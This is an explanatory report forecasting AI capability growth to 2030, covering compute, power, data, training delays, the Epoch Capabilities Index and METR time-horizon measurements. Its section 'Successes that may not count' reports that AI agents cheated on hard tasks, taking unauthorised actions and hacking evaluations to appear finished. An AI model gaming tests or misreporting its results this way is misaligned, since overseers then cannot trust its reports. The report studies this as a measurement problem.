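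Revenue is the best reason to expect investment to continue. Epoch AI's projection assumed that AI developers' revenue would keep tripling each year and pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, this revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026, reaching about $100 billion a year. One more tripling would meet the projection about two years early. However, developers spend much of this revenue on chips rather than keeping it as profit.

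### Power

The power needed for the largest training run has roughly doubled every year. If that trend continues, it will reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. In November 2026, the largest AI data centres were approaching one gigawatt, so reaching 10 would take another tenfold increase in three to four years. OpenAI has committed to 12 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia. One 10-gigawatt training run would use most of that.

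Epoch AI thinks power is unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that the problem can be solved after that. Developers already train some models across several data centres, and they can add gas turbines or solar panels with batteries without waiting for the public grid. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it.

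National electricity supply may also limit AI's growth. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI will use about 4% of American electricity by 2028 if chip sales hold steady. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to 40%. Other estimates for 2028 range from 3.5% to over 8%, and at the high end even a fivefold increase would be implausible. Construction is also behind schedule. ServerNews reports that by June 2026, work had begun on only half of the American data centres due to open that year. Electricity may not be the cause of every delay, but the delays suggest that money alone cannot deliver capacity on time.

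### Data

Human-written public text is the input closest to running out. Epoch AI estimates the stock at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. DeepMind's 2022 results imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP run would therefore need about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens. That is within the estimated range but leaves little room to discard poor text. Developers also often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter to make the finished model smaller and cheaper to run.

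Images, audio and video might increase the stock of training data tenfold or more, if training on them improves valuable skills as much as training on text does. There is more evidence for synthetic data, which models write themselves. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and the model generated trillions of tokens during training. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024.

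This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. For a business strategy or an essay, developers have to rely on slow human graders or on another model, which may be wrong. 80,000 Hours regards this as the strongest case against rapid progress, because much professional work consists of long, poorly defined tasks with no quick test of success. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. A forecaster who looks only at mathematics and programming would miss most of the shortage's effect.

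### Reasoning training and algorithmic efficiency

Developers make reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results. In 2024, reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, and DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on it for R1, so companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. By October 2026, it used most of training compute, so it can now grow only about as fast as the total.

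As a made-up example, suppose reinforcement learning rose from 1% to 60% of training compute in two years, while total training compute grew fivefold a year. The compute used for reinforcement learning would have grown 1,500-fold, or nearly 40-fold a year. After that, raising its share to 100% would less than double that compute. If a one-time shift like this explains part of the faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index since reasoning models arrived, the index's recent rate of 14 points a year is too high to extend to 2030 unless another method takes over. 80,000 Hours expects at least one new source of progress by then, since one has appeared every year or two.

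Better algorithms provide the rest of the growth. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about tenfold every two years, or a little over threefold a year. Combined with fourfold growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. DeepSeek's V3 model provides a rough check on the algorithmic trend. The final training run for GPT-4 probably cost about $40 million, so a tenfold fall would bring the cost of an equally good model to $4 million two years later. DeepSeek reported $6 million for V3, which was somewhat better than GPT-4.

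The rate of efficiency gain is much less certain than the growth in compute. The review that Bengio chairs puts efficiency gains at between twofold and sixfold a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute could be growing between 10-fold and 30-fold a year, so it is hard to say what the current rate of input growth is.

Efficiency gains may not make up for a shortage of chips either. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, and each discovery tends to be harder than the last. Companies have responded by hiring more people. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, but continuing to grow tenfold every four years would soon exhaust the supply of qualified people. Epoch AI also treats compute and algorithms as complements, but calls this a key uncertainty, because capabilities could improve faster than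 it projects if good ideas do not need much more hardware.

### Deliberate delays

Companies may also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not object, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

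The delay is expected to have only a tiny effect on capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that including the delay in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and makes up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

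Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In Lifland's model, the 60-to-90-day wait delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, if it applies to every improvement from January 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

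All these figures come from one family of models, in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, and nobody has tested them against a real delay. They are still a useful guide to scale. Voluntary measures of this size would barely change a forecast for 2030. A law that stopped large training runs, or an agreement between the United States and China, could change it completely, but past trends can't be used to estimate how likely either is.

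### Whether progress must accelerate or slow

80,000 Hours argues that AI has improved quickly because compute and the research workforce have both grown exponentially, and that neither can keep growing at the present rate much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will earn enough money and do enough research to sustain its own improvement, or progress will slow. The charity expects this turning point between 2028 and 2032.

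Growth must eventually slow, because a single training run cannot use more than all the world's chips and capital spending cannot grow by 84% a year for long. When it will slow is much less certain. The estimate for ASML rests partly on remarks by one industry analyst, Dylan Patel. Chip makers have also never had customers with trillions of dollars in revenue, who could pay for more factories and machines and so delay the slowdown. On the other hand, the slowdown could come as early as 2027 or 2028 if data centres are late or lenders pull back.

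Progress could also hold steady instead of accelerating or slowing. Human researchers might find another method as productive as reasoning training, which would keep progress going without much help from AI. Or AI might help just enough to offset the weaker growth in inputs and keep the overall rate roughly constant. But AI would have to help a lot. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve eightfold a year instead of threefold to keep effective compute growing twelvefold. Nothing in the argument implies that AI's contribution would stop at that level, so a constant rate after the limits take hold would be something of a coincidence.

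However, the limits arrive late in a forecast that ends in 2030. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year in 2027 and 2028. In 2029 and 2030, compute grows by only 50% a year while efficiency still triples annually, so effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale used in scaling laws, each of the last two years brings about 60% of the earlier yearly gain. The total gain over the four years is about 80% of what a constant rate would have produced.

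80,000 Hours thinks that if the research workforce stopped growing quickly as well, progress that used to take two years would take five to seven. The four-year total would then be 64–70% of the gain expected at a constant rate. Input limits on this timetable would remove between a fifth and a third of the expected gain by the end of 2030, and less by the start of that year. They justify lowering a constant-rate forecast for the last two years of the decade, but they don't support forecasting a plateau near the 2026 level.

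## Combined test scores and whether progress has sped up

Limits on inputs could lower a constant-rate forecast by a fifth to a third, but a forecaster still has to estimate that rate. This requires a measure that covers several generations of models without reaching a ceiling, which no single benchmark does.

### Why single benchmarks make poor trend lines

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, saturated faster than that once models began to make headway. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's best model scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, and that its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 88%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to Latent Space. A line fitted to the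 2025 scores would have been nearly flat, and scores are now too close to 100% for the benchmark to measure much further progress.

A test that is too hard is equally uninformative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Scores therefore tend to follow an S-curve even when ability rises steadily, and the apparent speed of progress depends on how close the test's difficulty is to the models' ability.

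Writing a better test doesn't fully solve this. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely, but only within a narrow range. Spreading the same questions over many difficulty levels widens the range but leaves so few at each level that the results become noisy.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI places models and benchmarks on the same scale. When one model takes both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores indicate how much harder the second test is. Other models take the hard test and an even harder one, and these overlaps make it possible to compare GPT-4 with models that never took the same tests. The current version combines 41 benchmarks.

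The formula comes from item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams:

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the test, both in points on the same scale. The slope a determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In an exam, p is the chance of answering one question correctly, but the ECI uses p for the expected score on a whole benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

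For example, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, has an ECI of about 142 at its medium setting, where it scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. If the slope is 0.15 for both tests, a round number chosen for illustration, the formula gives the mock competition a difficulty of 133.6 and FrontierMath a difficulty of 151.7. With these difficulties, the formula also predicts the scores of stronger models.

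| Ability (θ) | Mock competition (b = 133.6) | FrontierMath (b = 151.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 78% | 19% |
| 152 | 94% | 51% |
| 162 | 99% | 82% |

Ability rises by ten points at each step, but the gain on the mock competition shrinks from 16 percentage points to 5, which looks like a sharp slowdown. On FrontierMath, the gains are nearly equal, at 32 and 31 percentage points.

Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that best reproduced the scores. The size of a point is arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) at 150.

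A single number simplifies a model's abilities but summarizes them fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. But Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming test than their overall ability predicted and worse on a test using images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. A high ECI also doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

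The formula doesn't use dates, but the best scores still rise roughly linearly over time. They also correlate closely with the logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete (R² = 0.85). Equal yearly gains on the index therefore correspond to constant percentage growth in task length, so the two readings of "steady" progress largely agree on this scale.

### A forecast for October 2028

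Ho and colleagues used different units, in which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They found that the best score had risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last large model without reasoning training, and GPT-5. Three more years at this rate would bring the best score to about 4.4 units in October 2028.

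They convert this into tasks that would take a person 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because their formula turns 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of 40-hour weeks. Changing the input by 0.1 units changes the task length by about 45%, so rounding alone can shift the estimate by several weeks.

Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Slower growth in compute could reduce the rate, and AI that helps with AI research could raise it. They estimate that better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. They also caution that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, leave out much economically useful work, and sometimes contain errors that prevent even a perfect model from scoring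 100%.

The forecast might prove too low. In a test on past data, extending the trend from September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every model that set a new record was a reasoning model. The actual forecast has also been too low so far. Its predicted gain of 0.55 units is about 13 points on the ECI scale, which would have brought the record to about 165 by November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by then, which put the forecast about eight months behind after little more than a year.

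### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Several analyses had already suggested that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to the same month, when the yearly gain rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points. The 90% interval for that speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The analysis compared only a straight line with a line that bends once, so it could not distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

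In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more thorough study using four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of the length of tasks that models complete half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. The other two were indexes Epoch AI built with the item response formula, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a programming test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The curves are listed below from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, where y is the score and t is time.

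| Curve | Form | Yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | One rate for each type, with a jump allowed |
| Bent line | Straight, with at most one change of slope | Constant, or constant before and after one date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
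| Power law | y = a + b(t + t<sub>0</sub>)<sup>p</sup>, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be<sup>ct</sup> | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t<sub>0</sub> − t) | Becomes infinite at date t<sub>0</sub> |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the error on later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI chose in advance to base its main comparison on errors up to six months ahead. It also checked whether removing single observations, or blocks of days, changed which curve performed best.

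Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models worked best across the ECI, task length and mathematics. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, and the trend for those models was then about two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. On individual measures, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

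WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change. This result is too weak to show that some abilities did not speed up, but it is a reason not to assume that all of them did.

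The three measures that accelerated focus mainly on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a computer can't easily check. An ECI trend is therefore a better baseline for technical work than for writing or business judgement.

The short test horizon also limits what the study can tell us about 2030. Epoch AI tested predictions at most 12 months ahead, and over that period a moderately bent curve and an explosive one can give similar results, though they diverge widely over four years. The study is good evidence against extending a single straight line from 2023, but it can't show which of the other curves will continue to fit.

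### A new rate or a one-time jump

The size of the acceleration depends partly on where the record begins. GPT-4 was unusually strong at release, about three points above the trend that Epoch AI later fitted to models without reasoning training. It led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. Starting the record with GPT-4 makes the following years look slow. Including models from as early as December 2021 raises the early rate from about 6 points a year to 8.3, and the later rate is then 1.85 times the early rate instead of 2.2 times.

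More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because new abilities show up in record scores sooner after they are developed. Epoch AI adjusted for this by spreading the gain between one record and the next evenly over the days between them. Its main conclusions did not change, so release timing is unlikely to have caused the acceleration, though it may exaggerate it.

A one-time jump in scores is harder to distinguish from a change in rate. On the day in September 2024 when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Epoch AI's two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Measuring across that gap would have made the jump look like faster progress. The best score rose by about 26 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 that December, then by about 12 points over the next twelve months.

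The jump may also explain why two analyses date the acceleration to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's earlier fit required its two line segments to meet, so it couldn't show a jump and had to start rising faster early to reach the higher level on time. The trend for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the older trend in February 2024, close to the reported break.

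Even with the jump removed, reasoning models improved at the faster rate from September 2024 to June 2026, which is too long for a single leap. The faster rate could still be temporary if much of it came from the one-time shift of compute to reinforcement learning.

### The Mythos jump and the latest scores

The question arose again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it appeared to make about six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports an outside estimate that it would score about 161 on the public index, or slightly less. Epoch AI's trend for that month was just under 160, with a 90% prediction interval reaching 164, so Mythos would be close to trend on this scale. However, the estimate rescales Anthropic's own figures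 and is not an independent test.

Todd suggests that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's probably contains more programming and more work in which the AI acts on its own, while the upper end of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. He considers four explanations for the jump. It may have been chance, perhaps helped by Anthropic catching up after falling behind its rivals. Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would fit the model's price being about five times as high. The model may have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case rapid gains should continue. Or AI may already have made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

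Todd finds chance and extra compute the most plausible explanations. His main objection to the research explanation is that the tools available while Anthropic was developing Mythos did not help researchers enough to produce a jump of that size.

The summer's public scores seemed to support him. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, within a point of Epoch AI's trend, and nothing released in July or August beat it. By the end of August the trend had risen to 165, which left the record score near the bottom of the prediction interval. Someone assessing the Mythos jump then could reasonably have concluded that it had no lasting effect.

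Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about six points above the trend for early November and at the upper edge of the 90% interval. From June to November, the record rose by about 27 points a year, almost exactly the pace of late 2024. Progress slowed in the year after that earlier burst, so five months of data aren't enough to establish a new rate.

Evidence from inside companies points more towards a lasting change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. He argues that unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. Outsiders can't check the unreleased models' scores as they can the public ones.

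Pre-training may also have become a source of progress again. OpenAI has published how well its models predict text after pre-training, before any reasoning training. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the best ECI score rose from 126 to 155. It then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. If the measure is sound, post-training produced nearly all of OpenAI's gains up to late 2025, and pre-training has contributed again since then. OpenAI concedes that it used little test data, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artefact. The renewed pre-training gains could also be a one-time catch-up after three flat years.

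### Which past period to average over

A steady-progress baseline has to add a yearly rate to the latest score, which was 174 in November 2026. The table shows the projected scores for the beginning of 2030 using the rates from different past periods.

| Period | Points a year | Score at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025, models without reasoning training | 6.4 | 194 |
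| March 2022 to November 2026, all models | 11.9 | 211 |
| March 2023 to November 2026, all models | 13.0 | 215 |
| September 2024 to June 2026, trend of reasoning models | 14.2 | 219 |
| September 2024 to November 2026, first and last records | 17.3 | 228 |
| June to November 2026 | 27.1 | 259 |

The best basis for a 2030 forecast is the whole record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the latest model, which gives a rate of 13 points a year. Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies favoured long records over short ones, and this record is already too short to cut further. It includes a slow year, the jump to reasoning models and the burst of late 2026. A forecast over several years should allow for all three kinds of period, since nobody knows which will come next. Extending the record back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022 lowers the rate by only about one point.

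The reasoning trend is the better choice for a forecast of six months or a year, because Epoch AI's split predicted best at six months. Using it for 2030 would raise the projected score by only about four points, or roughly three months of progress, because the full record now consists mostly of reasoning models. The rate of 6.4 points comes from a way of building frontier models that developers have largely abandoned, so using it makes sense only if recent methods are expected to stop producing gains. At the other extreme, using a rate of 27 points assumes that the pace of one burst of progress will continue indefinitely.

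These small differences on the index imply large differences in task length. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion to models up to 2025 in which task length doubles with every 4.5 points. With that conversion, the task length projected for 2030 is about 3 times as great at 14.2 points a year as at 11.9, and about 200 times as great at 17.3 as at 6.4.

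## The length of tasks AI can complete

A planner can learn little about what models will be able to do in 2030 from a forecast that they will score 215 on the ECI, because points on the index have no meaning outside it. Working time is easier to picture. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, measures the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It calls this length the model's time horizon and expresses it as the hours a skilled person would need. The OECD based its four scenarios on such measurements, and GO-Science's 12-hour figure for February 2026 matches METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

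### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's original set, as Ge and colleagues describe it, contained 170 tasks. They included 66 small software jobs, varied problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and some machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

METR then measures how long the tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality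 checks.

The model then attempts every task six times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it take many steps within limits on time and text. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and correct the affected scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, using the same S-shaped function as the ECI:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%. For p to be 80%, β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × e<sup>−1.39/β</sup>.

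The two horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply a β of about 0.58. The fitted curve gives a 63% chance of success on two-hour tasks and 28% on 24-hour tasks. Extended to 99% success, it gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

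Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for software that people need to rely on. His objection affects the forecast task length more than its growth rate, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. For Opus 4.5, the tenfold gap between the task lengths at those two success rates amounts to 3.4 doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, models would reach 80% success on a given task about two years after they reach 50%.

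A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task may be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

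### Shorter doubling times since 2023

To find the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against each frontier model's release date. In March 2025 it reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that, at that rate, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

In January 2026, METR revised the task set. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and corrected others whose descriptions were confusing or whose scoring was easy to cheat. METR then re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models could complete and compared how quickly that length doubled when measured from different starting dates.

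| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models. For the later period, the revision shortened the doubling time by a fifth without any change in the models. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The starting date matters more than the choice of tasks, since the rate from 2024 is more than twice the rate from 2019.

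METR revised the measure again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

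Earlier measurements give a check on that rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the time horizon of GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds and that of GPT-4 at four minutes. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September 2026 was 40 hours, the average doubling time is about 4.4 months since GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and about 4.6 months since GPT-4 in March 2023. Both figures are approximate because the task sets differ, but a doubling time of seven months no longer describes the past four years, and using it for the rest of the decade means forecasting a slowdown.

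### A projection to December 2030

The 80% horizon is the better one to project for a planner who wants AI to do useful work. This projection assumes it was 3.1 hours in April 2026, which is slightly cautious because Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model announced by then. December 2030 is 56 months later, so with a doubling time of D months the horizon will be 3.1 × 2<sup>56/D</sup> hours. The table assumes a 40-hour week and 2,080 working hours a year.

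| Doubling time | Doublings by December 2030 | 80% horizon | In working time | Reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.7 | 79 hours | 2 weeks | Early 2032 |
| 7 months | 8 | 790 hours | 4.6 months | Autumn 2029 |
| 4 months | 14 | 51,000 hours | 24 years | Spring 2028 |

All three rows describe steady progress, since each assumes a constant annual growth rate and would appear as a straight line on METR's chart. Yet the longest horizon is about 650 times the shortest. A forecast of "steady progress" therefore has to include a doubling time. Without one, it covers both an AI that can do a two-week job and one that can do more than half a career's work as a single task.

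Small differences between plausible doubling times greatly change the projected task length for December 2030. A doubling time of 4.5 months gives about 8 working years, the latest reported figure of 3.6 months gives about 72, and METR's 89 days gives nearly 900. The starting value matters much less. Starting from 4 hours instead of 3.1 raises every result by only 30%.

The input limits expected later in the decade would reduce these figures. If they removed between a fifth and a third of the gain, as the earlier calculation from compute and staffing suggests, 14 doublings would become roughly 9.3 to 11.2. The 80% horizon in December 2030 would then be about 1 to 3.5 years of working time instead of 24, which is still above the figure in the seven-month row.

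The longest projections are also hard to interpret as task lengths. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be divided, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. People complete projects worth decades of labour by splitting them among a team, and nobody can time one person on a 24-year task. A horizon of 51,000 hours is best read as a forecast that length alone would no longer stop AI from completing work of this kind.

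### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR has few tasks at the lengths that now matter. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly all the long ones, METR can set a minimum for its horizon but has little evidence of how much longer it might be. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

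When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus reports a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos, so the best estimate was at the limit of what METR could reliably measure. The 80% horizon was less affected because it falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has many more.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertain timings, failed human attempts and tasks that no person had completed. An error as large as the typical difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon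 is too long by that factor too, so the slope of the trend line stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If METR's strongest testers took on the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for an average professional. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. Progress would be slower if METR's experts overestimated how long the untimed tasks would take. ErnestScribbler could not check whether stronger testers took on harder tasks without more data from METR.

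Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was roughly linear. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

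This makes the recent acceleration harder to dismiss. By Lee's figures, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then reached 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. The tenfold rise on the easy part of the scale took longer than the eighteenfold rise on the hard part. If Fithian is right, METR's chart makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, and so understates how much progress has sped up since.

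### Successes that may not count

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished. In several apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated, for example by hacking the evaluation.

The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how attempts to cheat were scored. METR (2026) normally counts them as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not endorse any of the three estimates.

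When a model cheats on a task, no way of scoring the run reliably measures its ability. Counting the run as a failure can understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a fault in the test. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two models of equal ability could therefore have very different horizons, and a trend drawn through their results would partly reflect changes in behaviour.

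### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are also easier to define and check than most professional work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: scoring is automatic, no task involves cooperating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the people whose times set the scale were few and unrepresentative, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

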